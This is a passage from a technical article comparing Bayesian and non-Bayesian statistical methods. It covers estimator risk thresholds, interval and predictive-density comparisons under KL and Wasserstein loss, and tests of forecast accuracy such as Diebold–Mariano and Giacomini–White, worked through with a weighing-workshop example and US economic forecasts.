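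This is good evidence that people with only vague knowledge can beat a small sample. But ten pages is a very small sample, and all 99 students faced the same true value, so the result amounts to one test problem rather than 99. Counting wins also ignores how large each win was. Neath and Langenfeld cite a student who guessed 0.73 and put a weight of 0.8 on the data as an example of a reasonable weight making up for a bad guess. For this student, Δ is about 8.8, just under the limit of 9, and the sampling risk is 99% of the sample proportion's. With no weight on the data, the same guess would have had nearly nine times the sample proportion's risk.

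### The threshold for intervals

Neath and Langenfeld extend the comparison to 95% intervals. The non-Bayesian interval is F ± 1.96σ. The Bayesian interval is B ± 1.96σ√a, which has a different centre and is shorter, by about 11% when a = 0.8.

A fair comparison needs a loss under which each side's interval is the best one given its own assumptions. Neath and Langenfeld use a loss equal to 0.025 times the interval's length plus, when the interval misses the true value, the distance from that value to the nearest endpoint. Minimising posterior risk under this loss gives the interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior, which is the standard Bayesian interval when the posterior is normal. With a flat prior, the same procedure gives the non-Bayesian interval. A more obvious loss is 1 for missing the true value plus a penalty proportional to length, but they show that its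 Bayes rule is wider than the standard Bayesian interval, which would therefore be at a disadvantage.

With σ = 1, the non-Bayesian interval has a sampling risk of about 0.117, of which 0.098 comes from its length and 0.019 from misses. A Bayesian interval can therefore have lower risk by being shorter, even if its misses are slightly worse. The threshold has no simple formula, but its shape is similar to the one for point estimates. At a = 0.8, the guess can be off by about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 3 for a point estimate.

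The two thresholds differ most when the Bayesian ignores the data (a = 0). The interval then shrinks to the single point θ₀, which beats the non-Bayesian interval only if it lies within about 0.117 standard deviations of the truth. Of the 99 students, 9 had guesses that accurate, but 90 had intervals with lower risk than the non-Bayesian one when they used the weights they had chosen.

The result depends heavily on the loss function. Among the 90 winning intervals, 14 contained the true value less than 95% of the time over repeated samples, and one contained it only 69% of the time. The student who produced that interval guessed 0.11 and gave the data a weight of 0.3. The interval wins because its misses tend to be small and the loss function penalizes small misses lightly. Someone who needs an interval to contain the true value 95% of the time would reject it.

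### Can anyone know in advance that a prior will win?

The formula behind "misguided and stubborn" is correct, but whether a prior fits either word depends on the true θ, which nobody knows. A weight of 0.5 on the data is sensible if the prior guess is off by one standard deviation and too low if it is off by two. A confident Bayesian and a stubborn one may have the same θ₀ and a, and differ only in the θ they are estimating. The threshold can therefore be used to explain afterwards why an estimator did well, but not to justify a prior beforehand.

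For a single normal mean, no method of choosing the weight from the data is guaranteed to beat F, even though F shows roughly how far the guess is from the truth. F is admissible in this case, so any such method must have higher risk than F at some θ, unless it has the same risk everywhere. The James–Stein estimator avoids this restriction only because it combines three or more means.

Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, apply empirical Bayes to a single proportion. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data, usually by choosing the prior under which the observed data are most probable. If 4 of 16 pieces have scratches, the probability of that count keeps rising as the beta prior concentrates around 4/16, so no finite α and β are best. In the limit, the estimate is the sample proportion, 4/16. Matching the prior's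 moments to the single count also fails, because the resulting equations are inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues add that even for several proportions at once, no James–Stein-type estimator improves on the sample proportions for all true values of those proportions.

A Bayesian estimator can be guaranteed to beat the unadjusted reading when θ cannot lie far from the prior guess. Suppose a reliable gauge has rejected every piece that deviates by more than 2 milligrams, and the balance has a standard deviation of 1 milligram. With a prior guess of zero, Δ is at most 4, so any weight on the reading between 0.6 and 1 makes the estimator dominate the unadjusted reading over the whole permitted range. *Estimation of a multivariate normal mean with a bounded signal to noise* (2012) proves a related result for several means with an unknown error variance. If the squared means average at most half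 the error variance, a whole class of Bayes estimators dominates the unadjusted readings. If they average no more than the error variance, even estimating every mean as zero dominates the unadjusted readings.

This guarantee depends on which non-Bayesian estimator is used for comparison, because a non-Bayesian who knows about the gauge would not report a deviation of 5 either. Under the same bound, the maximum likelihood estimate replaces any reading above 2 with 2 and any reading below −2 with −2. Its sampling risk is about 0.92 at θ = 0 and 0.50 at θ = 2. A Bayesian who multiplies the reading by 0.7 has risks of 0.49 and 0.85 at those values, so the risk functions cross again when both estimators use the bound.

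## How do Bayesian and plug-in predictive distributions compare?

When the forecast is a full probability distribution, a Bayesian method can have lower sampling risk at every parameter value than the plug-in forecast, the usual non-Bayesian method. The plug-in forecast is too narrow because it ignores uncertainty about the parameter, while the Bayesian predictive distribution is wider. How much the extra width helps depends on the loss, and under some losses it does not help.

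### Scoring a distribution

Suppose a forecaster issues a density q for tomorrow's reading, and the reading turns out to be y. The logarithmic score is −log q(y), using natural logarithms. It is low if q put a high density on the outcome and very high if q put almost none there. The lowest possible expected score comes from issuing the true density, f(y | θ). Kullback–Leibler (KL) loss is the expected score of q minus that minimum:

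L(θ, q) = ∫ f(y | θ) log [f(y | θ)/q(y)] dy.

KL loss is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and it is zero only if q matches the true density. We call the sampling risk under this loss KL risk.

A KL risk of 0.1 means that the forecast density at the outcome is, as a geometric average, about 90% of the true density. Mukherjee and Johnstone (2012), in *Exact minimax estimation of the predictive density in sparse Gaussian models*, mention two practical meanings. In data compression, KL loss is the extra average code length from using the forecast q instead of the true density. For an investor who bets repeatedly, the forecast with the lowest KL risk gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth.

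### Why the posterior predictive distribution is the Bayes rule

The posterior risk of q is its KL loss averaged over π(θ | x). Only the term −∫ f(y | θ) log q(y) dy involves q, and its posterior average is −∫ p(y | x) log q(y) dy, where

p(y | x) = ∫ f(y | θ) π(θ | x) dθ

is the posterior predictive distribution. The posterior risk of q therefore exceeds that of p(y | x) by

∫ p(y | x) log [p(y | x)/q(y)] dy.

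This has the same form as KL loss, so it is never negative. The posterior predictive distribution therefore has the lowest posterior risk for every data set. If the prior is proper and the risks are finite, swapping the order of averaging shows that it also has the lowest integrated KL risk. George, Liang and Xu (*Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback-Leibler loss*, 2006) credit the integrated risk result to John Aitchison (1975).

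Plugging in the posterior mean therefore gives a Bayesian a higher posterior risk than using the predictive distribution. In the workshop example, with a standard normal prior and one reading x, plugging in x/2 gives a variance of 1 instead of the predictive distribution's 3/2, and the posterior risk is 0.047 higher for every value of x.

### The normal case

Take n readings of one piece, each with variance 1, and let x̄ be their average. Consider normal forecasts with mean x̄ and variance v. The KL loss is

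½[log v + (1 + (x̄ − θ)²)/v − 1],

and (x̄ − θ)² averages 1/n over repeated samples, so the KL risk is

½[log v + (1 + 1/n)/v − 1].

The plug-in forecast has v = 1 and risk 1/(2n). Risk is smallest when v = 1 + 1/n, the variance of the predictive distribution under a flat prior, where it equals ½ log(1 + 1/n). Neither risk depends on θ, and log(1 + 1/n) is always less than 1/n, so the flat-prior forecast dominates the plug-in forecast.

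Here a Bayesian forecast does better than the plug-in forecast on a criterion that uses no prior. The point estimates in the previous section beat the unadjusted reading only when the prior guess was reasonably close to the truth. A flat prior involves no such guess, and the forecast based on it has the same centre as the plug-in forecast.

With an informative prior, the result again depends on θ. The table compares four forecasts from a single reading.

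| Forecast | Mean and variance | KL risk | At θ = 0 | At θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in X | x, 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Flat prior | x, 2 | ½ log 2 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Plug in X/2 | x/2, 1 | 1/8 + θ²/8 | 0.125 | 1.250 |
| Standard normal prior | x/2, 3/2 | 0.119 + θ²/12 | 0.119 | 0.869 |

The standard normal prior gives a better forecast than the flat prior only when θ is within about 1.65 of zero. But its forecast is better than plugging in X/2 at every θ, so the wider distribution is better whether the forecast is centred at X or at X/2.

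The plug-in forecast is too narrow because it allows only for tomorrow's error, which has variance 1, while the difference between today's reading and tomorrow's has variance 2. Its 95% interval, x ± 1.96, contains tomorrow's reading about 83% of the time.

Even so, the plug-in forecast usually scores better. Its density is higher whenever tomorrow's reading falls within 1.18 milligrams of today's, which happens about 60% of the time. Its score is better by at most 0.35 on those days, but worse by 1.9 when the readings differ by 3 milligrams. The wider forecast scores better on average because of these occasional large misses.

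The difference shrinks quickly with more data. With ten readings, the risks are 0.0500 and 0.0477, and in large samples they differ by about 1/(4n²). According to *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007), the leading term of KL risk is p/(2n) for both plug-in forecasts and Bayesian forecasts with smooth positive priors, where p is the number of parameters. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regression* (2023) calls plugging in the maximum likelihood estimate a "malpractice". This is too harsh for one mean and a hundred readings, but fairer when a model has many parameters relative to the data.

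### Other routes to the wider forecast

A non-Bayesian can also derive the wider distribution. The difference between the new reading and x̄ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1/n, whatever θ is. Centring that distribution at x̄ gives the same forecast as a flat prior. *Bayesian prediction regions and density estimation with type-2 censored data* (2024) lists such methods and likelihood-based ones as non-Bayesian alternatives to plugging in.

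Kuboki (1993), in *Inferential distributions for non-Bayesian predictive fit*, instead considers the estimates that a further, unobserved sample might produce, given the observed data. Averaging the plug-in forecast over those estimates widens it. As the imagined sample grows, his method reproduces the Bayesian forecast under Jeffreys' prior for a broad class of models. Jeffreys' prior is a default that the sampling model determines, and it is flat for a normal mean. The dominance result is therefore evidence against ignoring parameter uncertainty, and a non-Bayesian can accept the result without adopting a prior.

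Ignoring that uncertainty can make the KL risk infinite in other models. Suppose we forecast a second exponential lifetime from the first, x. Maximum likelihood estimates the mean lifetime as x. When x is tiny, the plug-in forecast gives almost no density to an ordinary lifetime, and this happens often enough to make its risk infinite. *Bayesian Prediction in Gamma Models* (Komaki, 2026) shows that the same is true of every plug-in forecast whose estimate is a fixed multiple of x. Even a forecast that ignores the data and assumes some fixed mean dominates all of these forecasts.

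Under a prior proportional to 1/θ, which is Jeffreys' prior here, the predictive density for the second lifetime is x/(x + y)². Its tail is heavy enough that a very small x does little harm to the forecast, and its KL risk is 0.42 whatever the true mean is. With two past lifetimes instead of one, the plug-in forecast at the maximum likelihood estimate has a finite risk of 0.73, and the Bayesian forecast has a risk of 0.23. Komaki also proves that the Bayesian forecast is admissible.

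### Shrinkage in three or more dimensions

The flat-prior forecast for normal means is minimax in any number of dimensions and admissible in one or two. According to George and colleagues, Komaki proved in 2001 that the forecast from the harmonic prior dominates it in three or more dimensions. The harmonic prior is also improper, with density proportional to ‖θ‖^−(p−2), where p is the number of means and ‖θ‖ is the distance of the mean vector θ from zero. Komaki's result parallels the James–Stein result for point estimates.

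George and colleagues give general conditions under which a Bayesian predictive distribution dominates the one from a flat prior. They assume that the past and future observations are normal and independent given the means, with known variances and no correlation between coordinates, and that the density of the data under the prior is finite everywhere. Dominance then follows if the prior is superharmonic and not flat. A density is superharmonic if its value at any point is at least as high as its average over any sphere centred there. In one or two dimensions, the only positive superharmonic functions over the whole space are constant, so only the flat prior is superharmonic.

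A weaker condition applies to the density of the data instead of to the prior. The square root of that density must be superharmonic at every noise variance from v_w to v_x, and strictly superharmonic over some region. Here v_x is the variance of the past observation, and v_w is the variance of the best weighted average of the past and future observations. Some proper priors meet this condition in five or more dimensions.

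An identity in George and Xu, in *Bayesian Predictive Density Estimation*, explains why the conditions match those for point estimates:

reduction in KL risk = ½ ∫ [reduction in squared-error risk at noise variance v]/v² dv,

where v runs from v_w to v_x. The reductions are relative to the flat prior, and the point estimates are posterior means. If the posterior mean has lower risk than the unadjusted readings at all these noise levels, the predictive distribution must also have lower KL risk. For one piece and a standard normal prior, the integral from 1/2 to 1 gives 0.227 − θ²/12, which is the difference between the two Bayesian rows of the table.

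Suppose the workshop weighs ten pieces today and forecasts tomorrow's ten readings. The forecast that plugs in today's readings has a KL risk of 5, and the flat-prior forecast has a risk of 3.47. The harmonic-prior forecast has a risk of log 2, or 0.69, if all ten pieces are exactly nominal, and its risk approaches 3.47 from below as the true deviations grow.

Plugging in the James–Stein estimate improves the forecast's centre but leaves it just as narrow. With unit variances, a plug-in forecast's KL risk is half the squared-error risk of its estimate. The James–Stein forecast therefore has a risk of 1 when every piece is nominal, about 3.1 when the squared deviations sum to 10, and about 4.7 when they sum to 100. Its risk is lower than the flat-prior forecast's in the first two cases and higher in the third.

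George and Xu's simulations also show large gains near the point that the prior favours, but these fade rapidly with distance. A forecaster with several plausible targets can use a mixture of priors that shrinks toward whichever target fits the data best. In their simulation with two targets, the mixture gained almost as much near each target as a prior centred there. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian prediction* (Komaki, 2006) extends shrinkage to models beyond the normal, but its dominance result holds only in large samples and only for models that satisfy certain geometric conditions.

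A Bayesian predictive distribution with a poorly chosen prior can still do worse than a plug-in forecast. Mukherjee and Johnstone study many normal means, nearly all zero. For 10,000 pieces, of which at most 100 deviate from nominal, with equal past and future variances, their large-sample formulas give the following worst-case KL risks.

| Best forecast of each kind | Worst-case KL risk |
|---|---|
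| Any forecast | about 230 |
| Plug-in | about 460 |
| Bayesian with independent normal priors | about 3,470 |

The best plug-in forecast has twice the lowest possible risk. Choosing the width of a normal forecast as well as its centre does not lower this risk in large samples. Normal priors do far worse because they shrink small and large readings by the same proportion. Mukherjee and Johnstone's near-optimal forecast is partly Bayesian. It uses a prior with most of its mass at zero for small readings and a flat prior for large ones.

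### How the ranking depends on the loss

Matsuda and Strawderman (2019), in *Predictive Density Estimation under the Wasserstein Loss*, measure error by how far probability must move to turn the forecast into the true distribution. This measure suits a firm that distributes stock according to a demand forecast and later pays to move it. For one-dimensional normal distributions, the squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. In the workshop, plugging in X has a risk of 1 and the flat-prior forecast has a risk of 1 + (√2 − 1)², or about 1.17, so the plug-in forecast has the lower risk here, while the flat-prior forecast has the lower risk under KL loss.

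Matsuda and Strawderman prove that, when only the location is unknown, a plug-in forecast with the same mean dominates any forecast of a different shape. The Bayes rule under this loss is therefore a plug-in forecast at the posterior mean. George and Xu note that the posterior predictive distribution also stops being the Bayes rule under a smaller change to the loss, combining KL divergence in both directions.

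A forecaster who needs only a single number may gain nothing from the extra width. Under squared error, only the mean of the distribution matters. The plug-in and flat-prior forecasts both have mean x, so the flat-prior forecast's KL advantage does not carry over to squared error. A shrinkage prior can still improve the mean, but plugging in its posterior mean gives the same point forecast as the full Bayesian predictive distribution.

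The width matters again when a decision depends on rare outcomes. Suppose the workshop wants the probability that tomorrow's reading will exceed today's by more than 3 milligrams. The plug-in forecast gives 0.13%, and the flat-prior forecast gives 1.7%, which is the actual frequency over repeated pairs of readings.

### A comparison on US economic data

Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, compared Bayesian and plug-in forecasts of seven US series, including consumption growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. They forecast all seven jointly, one quarter ahead, for the 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011. Each quarter they refitted the models to data from 1951 up to the previous quarter, then recorded each forecast's log density at the actual outcome. They used the revised figures available in 2012, so the exercise only approximates what a forecaster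 could have done at the time.

Their main comparison covers a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, whose equations come from economic theory; a dynamic factor model, in which a few hidden factors drive the shared movements of the series; and a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from recent values of all the series. The plug-in forecasts used the posterior mode, the parameter value with the highest posterior density. The columns for each period give the total log density of the full Bayesian forecasts minus that of the plug-in forecasts.

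| Model | Parameters | 1966–84 | 1985–2007 | 2008–11 | All quarters | Average gain in density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE | 39 | 33 | −3 | 1 | 31 | 18% |
| Dynamic factor | 99 | 40 | 6 | 5 | 51 | 32% |
| Vector autoregression | 231 | 144 | −8 | 7 | 143 | 118% |

The mean total gain is 75.15, and exp(75.15/184) is 1.504, which gives Amisano and Geweke's headline figure of a 50.4% improvement in the probability given to the outcomes. The gain varies widely between models and grows with the number of parameters, as it should if parameter uncertainty is the cause. Both forecasts use the same prior and posterior, so the comparison tests how much ignoring that uncertainty worsens the forecast and provides little evidence about how Bayesian estimates compare with non-Bayesian ones.

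Nearly all of the gain comes from the volatile years before 1985. In the calmer period from 1985 to 2007, the plug-in forecasts did better for two of the three models and for a second version of the vector autoregression. The workshop example shows the same pattern, since the wider forecast loses a little on ordinary days and gains a lot on surprising ones. Amisano and Geweke found no systematic difference between the centres of the two forecasts, so someone who wanted only point forecasts would probably have gained little from the Bayesian approach.

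The gain for the vector autoregression is much larger than the normal theory suggests. Parameter uncertainty made up about 8% to 10% of its predictive variance for each series, on average. With a correct normal model and seven independent series, leaving out that much variance would lower the predictive density by only about 2%. The correlations between the series and the scarce early data may explain part of the gap. Amisano and Geweke's tests also rejected all three models, mainly because extreme outcomes occurred more often than the forecasts implied. Including parameter uncertainty widens the forecasts, which partly makes up for this error too.

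## What can a record of past forecasts show?

A forecaster's average loss over past forecasts estimates the sampling risk of the forecasting method. Calculating this average takes only the forecasts, the outcomes and a loss function. We can therefore compare a Bayesian, a non-Bayesian and an expert who works by instinct without asking any of them for a prior, a posterior or a model. But the comparison is a poor guide to future forecasts if conditions change, the record is short, or one forecaster had better information than another.

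### From average loss to risk

For forecasts f₁, …, f_n and outcomes y₁, …, y_n, the average loss is

(1/n) Σ L(y_t, f_t).

Elliott and Timmermann treat forecasting as a decision problem, in which a good forecast leads to low expected loss when somebody acts on it. Forecasters can't calculate the expected loss, so they look for a method with a low average loss on past data and hope that its expected loss is close to that average.

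Suppose the workshop weighs each new piece twice, and two forecasters predict the second reading from the first. One repeats the first reading and the other halves it. If the pieces' deviations have mean 0 and variance 1, then as the record grows, the average squared error approaches 2 for the forecaster who repeats the reading and 1.5 for the one who halves it. We can compare the two forecasters without knowing that variance, because the record reflects the pieces the workshop actually made.

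The ranking can reverse if the pieces change. If a worn lathe raises the variance of the deviations to 4, repeating becomes better than halving, but the old record still ranks halving above repeating.

Even under stable conditions, the record may need to be long. With a variance of 1, halving reduces the expected loss by 25%. But the difference between the two losses on a single piece has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.9, so about 110 pieces are needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

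Competitors also need to forecast the same things. Suppose forecaster A has an average loss of 1 on 80 calm days and 6 on 20 turbulent days, or 2 overall. Forecaster B forecasts only on the calm days and has an average loss of 1.5. B's record looks better, although A did better on the days when both made forecasts.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, recommend comparing forecasts for the same dates and horizons, fixing all settings before the test period, saving each forecast before the outcome is known, and using only data that were available on the forecast date. The last recommendation is hard to follow in economics because statistical agencies often revise their figures years later.

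The loss function should match the forecaster's goal. Elliott and Timmermann cite evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth tend to be cautious, which makes sense if overpredicting growth does more harm than underpredicting it. Squared error treats these mistakes equally, so it could rank such forecasts below ones that are less useful to the Federal Reserve.

### Three kinds of expected loss

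Elliott and Timmermann describe two kinds of expected loss, one given the data and one averaged over the data. Both hold θ fixed, so neither is posterior risk, which averages over θ. Suppose a piece has a true deviation of 3 and a first reading of 2. The table gives the expected squared error of forecasting its second reading.

| | Repeat the reading | Halve the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss given the reading, at θ = 3 | 2 | 5 |
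| Sampling risk at θ = 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Posterior risk at a reading of 2, standard normal prior | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A record of past forecasts can estimate different quantities, depending on how the forecasters made their forecasts. If they use the reading of 2 to forecast every later reading of the piece, their average losses approach the values in the top row. If they make a new forecast each day from the latest reading of the same piece, the averages approach the values in the middle row. If they forecast a new piece each time, the averages approach integrated risk, with the workshop's actual distribution of deviations in place of a prior.

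We could estimate the posterior risk at a reading of 2 by selecting the pieces whose first reading was close to 2 and averaging the losses on their second readings. The result would match the bottom row only if the actual distribution of deviations matched the prior. This needs a long record, since few pieces have a first reading close to any particular value.

*Algorithm-Driven SVARs* (2026) combines a posterior with a record in another way, by averaging the forecast loss on held-out data over many draws from a posterior. Under squared error, this average equals the loss of the mean forecast plus the variance of the forecasts across draws. In the workshop, using draws of θ as forecasts gives an average loss of (y − x/2)² + 1/2 under the standard normal prior. A forecaster who issued x/2 would have a loss of only (y − x/2)², so the extra 1/2 reflects the width of the posterior and not an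 error in the forecast.

### Why fitted data are not a record

A method's errors are usually smaller on the data used to fit it than on new data. For least squares with k coefficients and T observations, Elliott and Timmermann give an expected squared error of σ²(1 − k/T) on the fitted data and σ²(1 + k/T) on new data, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 10 coefficients and 50 observations, these are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ². Least squares fits some of the noise in the original data, which lowers the error there and raises it on new data.

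Suppose that only two of the ten predictors matter. A regression on those two has an expected squared error of 0.96σ² on the fitted data and 1.04σ² on new data. The regression on all ten therefore has 17% lower expected error on the fitted data but about 15% higher expected error on new data. The formula for new data is a large-sample approximation that makes this second gap a little too small. For normally distributed predictors with known means, the exact expected error on new data with ten coefficients is 1.26σ².

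Holding back some data for testing avoids this problem, but good results in one period may not carry over to the next. Chen and Wang used data from before 2020 to choose among 192 versions of a transformer, a type of neural network, for forecasting US inflation, industrial production and interest rates. The chosen version had a validation loss of 0.255, compared with 0.303 for a simpler transformer. But on outcomes from 2020 to 2024, its average error relative to a forecast of no change was 0.987, compared with 0.926 for the simpler transformer and 0.795 for the lasso. The use of different error measures in the two periods may explain part of the reversal.

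The overall ranking also depended on how much weight each series received. The chosen transformer had lower errors than the lasso in seven of eight comparisons for inflation and industrial production, but it ranked behind the lasso overall because it had higher errors on interest rates at every horizon.

### Risk functions for forecasting methods

Even a perfect record of past forecasts shows a method's risk only under the conditions that produced it. Elliott and Timmermann used simulations to test how much the ranking of forecasting methods depends on those conditions. They gave each method 100 observations of an outcome and ten correlated predictors. Either three or six of the predictors mattered, and how strongly they mattered varied across the simulations.

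The study compared least squares on all ten predictors with several alternatives. The lasso can drop predictors and shrinks the coefficients of those it keeps. Post-lasso uses the lasso only to choose predictors, then estimates their coefficients by least squares. Complete subset regression averages the forecasts from every regression that uses exactly three predictors. Other methods used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra coefficients, either to choose one model or to weight the forecasts from all of them.

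No method was best in every case. The lasso and complete subset regression did well when the predictors were weak, but their errors grew as the coefficients moved away from zero. Methods that select predictors did better when some predictors were clearly useful and worse at intermediate strengths, where they often chose the wrong ones. With three relevant predictors, selection always beat least squares on all ten predictors, but with six it did not.

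The possible gain from choosing the right predictors was fairly small. By the formula above, least squares on all ten predictors has a risk of about 1.10σ², while a forecaster who knew which three mattered would have a risk of about 1.03σ², or 6% less. The plotted risks range from 1.02 to 1.14 with three relevant predictors and from 1.05 to 1.25 with six. Elliott and Timmermann left the lasso and complete subset regression off the graphs for strong predictors because these methods' errors became so large.

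None of these methods is explicitly Bayesian, but the results follow the same pattern as the threshold for Bayesian estimators, with zero as the prior guess. A forecaster who outperforms a rival on one economic series may therefore do worse than that rival on another, even if both records are long and accurate.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

One forecaster can have a lower average loss by luck. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test for this in 1995. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the formula for forecasts made h periods ahead:

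1. For each date, subtract one forecaster's loss from the other's to get a difference d_t.
2. Calculate the mean difference, d̄.
3. Calculate the variance of the differences, γ₀, and their autocovariances γ₁, …, γ_{h−1}. The autocovariance γ_k measures how differences k periods apart move together.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γ_{h−1})/n].

The autocovariances matter because forecasts made more than one period ahead overlap. A forecast made on Monday for Wednesday and one made on Tuesday for Thursday can both miss because of something that happens on Wednesday. The two errors then provide less information than two independent errors.

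Suppose A and B each make ten forecasts two days ahead, with these squared errors:

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| B's loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1.0 |

The squared deviations of the differences from their mean sum to 24, so γ₀ = 24/10 = 2.4. The products of neighbouring deviations sum to 5, so γ₁ = 5/10 = 0.5. The standard error is √[(2.4 + 2 × 0.5)/10] = 0.58, and the test statistic is 1/0.58, or about 1.72. Ignoring the autocovariance would have given a test statistic of 2.04.

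A common small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n], which is 0.85 here. The corrected statistic, 1.46, has a p-value of about 0.18 under a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. A's average loss is almost twice B's, but with only ten forecasts, the difference could be due to luck. The 95% interval for the difference, about −0.6 to 2.6, is also too wide to show that the forecasters are equally good.

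The test can mislead even with a very long record. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives an example in which the hypothesis of equal accuracy is true but the test statistic grows without limit.

Something similar happens in the workshop if forecasters never update their estimates. When θ is √3, repeating a reading and halving it have the same sampling risk. Suppose the first reading is 2, and one forecaster predicts 2 for every later reading while the other predicts 1. Their expected squared errors are 1.07 and 1.54, so as the record grows, the test will almost certainly favour repeating the reading. If the first reading had been 3, it would have favoured halving. The record only compares two particular forecasts, but the test uses it to compare the two methods.

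### Testing methods instead of models

In 1996 Kenneth West extended the theory to forecasts from estimated models. His test compares how accurate the models would be if their coefficients were estimated with unlimited data. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish this from comparing the models' accuracy with the coefficients that forecasters actually estimate.

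The distinction matters for Bayesian methods because West's approach leaves out any advantage that the prior gives in a small sample. If a Bayesian and a non-Bayesian fit the same model and their estimates would agree with unlimited data, their forecasts count as equally accurate under this approach. The two-predictor and ten-predictor regressions above also count as equally accurate, although their expected squared errors on new data are 1.04σ² and 1.2σ².

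Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the whole forecasting method, including the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of data. They require forecasters to use a limited number of recent observations, often a rolling window that drops the oldest observation as each new one arrives. Estimation error then never disappears, however long the record becomes. Their test also allows Bayesian estimation, which West's theory did not cover.

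They also made the comparison conditional on current information. In the published version of 2006, Giacomini and White distinguish two questions: which forecast was more accurate on average, and whether we can predict which will be more accurate at a future date. Suppose method A's expected loss is 3 higher than B's in recessions, which make up a quarter of all months, and 1 lower in other months. The average difference is zero, but a forecaster who can recognise a recession should switch to B when one begins.

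To run the test, the researcher chooses variables known at the time of the forecast, such as a constant and the latest loss difference. The researcher multiplies each variable by the next loss difference and averages the products over the record. If the averages are too far from zero, the researcher rejects the hypothesis that current information cannot predict which method will do better. The researcher then regresses past loss differences on the same variables to predict the next loss difference, and picks the method with the lower predicted loss.

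In the workshop, this comes close to comparing posterior risks. Under the standard normal prior, the posterior risk of repeating a reading x is x²/4 higher than that of halving it. A regression of past loss differences on x² would estimate the coefficient 1/4 without using a prior. If the actual variance of the deviations were 4, the coefficient would be −0.05, correctly indicating that repeating the reading is better.

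### Model selection, diffusion indexes and Bayesian shrinkage

Giacomini and White applied the test to 146 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 1998. They forecast four measures of real activity, including industrial production and employment, and four price indexes, at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. Each forecast used a window of about 150 months, so a regression on every available predictor would have had nearly as many coefficients as observations.

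They compared three ways of handling so many predictors. Sequential model selection removes predictors one at a time until most of those left are significant. Diffusion indexes summarise all the predictors in at most 12 factors. Bayesian shrinkage keeps every predictor but uses a prior that pulls the coefficients toward zero. The benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts each series from its own past values.

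For the measures of real activity, Giacomini and White report that Bayesian shrinkage beat the autoregression in 11 of 12 comparisons and diffusion indexes beat the autoregression in 7. Under absolute error, their table shows significant wins in only 9 comparisons for Bayesian shrinkage and 4 for diffusion indexes. Bayesian shrinkage beat diffusion indexes in 5 of 12 comparisons, and the other 7 showed no significant difference. Model selection did significantly worse than the autoregression in 10 of 12, probably because it often kept 40 or more predictors.

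For the price indexes, most differences from the autoregression were not significant, and Bayesian shrinkage sometimes did worse, mainly at the longer horizons.

This is good evidence for shrinkage when there are many predictors and little data, but weaker evidence for Bayesian methods in particular. The Bayesian estimate has the same formula as a ridge regression with different penalties on different coefficients, so a non-Bayesian could have produced identical forecasts. The study also involved 480 pairwise tests, counting a random-walk benchmark and both loss functions. At the 10% level, we would expect about 48 significant results even if no method were better than another. Giacomini and White warn against generalising to problems with fewer predictors, where model selection might do better.

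### Can the conditional hypothesis be true?

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, object that the hypothesis behind the conditional test is almost never true. For two forecasts f₁ and f₂ of an outcome y, the difference in squared error is

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂).

When two forecasts differ, the expected difference between their squared errors, given current information, is zero only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. Giacomini and White had already proved this and used it to simulate data. Zhu and Timmermann argue that real data would not behave this way. If an unusual observation enters one forecaster's estimation window and moves only that forecast by 2, the true expected outcome would have to move by 1 to stay halfway, but the economy does not respond to forecasters' estimation errors.

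They also prove that the hypothesis fails under rolling estimation whenever the expected outcome depends on data older than the window. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that it can never be valid under rolling estimation.

McCracken (2020), in a paper also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows that this claim is too strong. He compares a forecast that is always zero with one that is the average of the last R observations, and constructs a process whose expected next value is always half that average, so the hypothesis holds exactly. But he calls such examples strange and very unlikely to occur in economic data. If the hypothesis held between one bank's inflation forecasts and those of each of two other banks, the other two would have to issue identical forecasts.

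The workshop example is less contrived. If the deviations have a variance of exactly 3, the expected second reading is 3x/4, halfway between x and x/2, so repeating and halving have the same posterior risk at every reading. With any other variance, one method is better at every reading except zero, so even here the hypothesis holds only by coincidence.

I think McCracken's example shows only that the hypothesis is mathematically possible. If we already know it is false, we learn little by rejecting it, and the test should at least detect important differences. McCracken's simulations suggest that it often does not. When the forecaster's window had a different length from the one that made the hypothesis true, the simplest version of the test usually rejected well under 25% of the time, except with 1,000 forecasts. The predicted loss differences are more useful than the p-value, provided someone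 checks them on later data.

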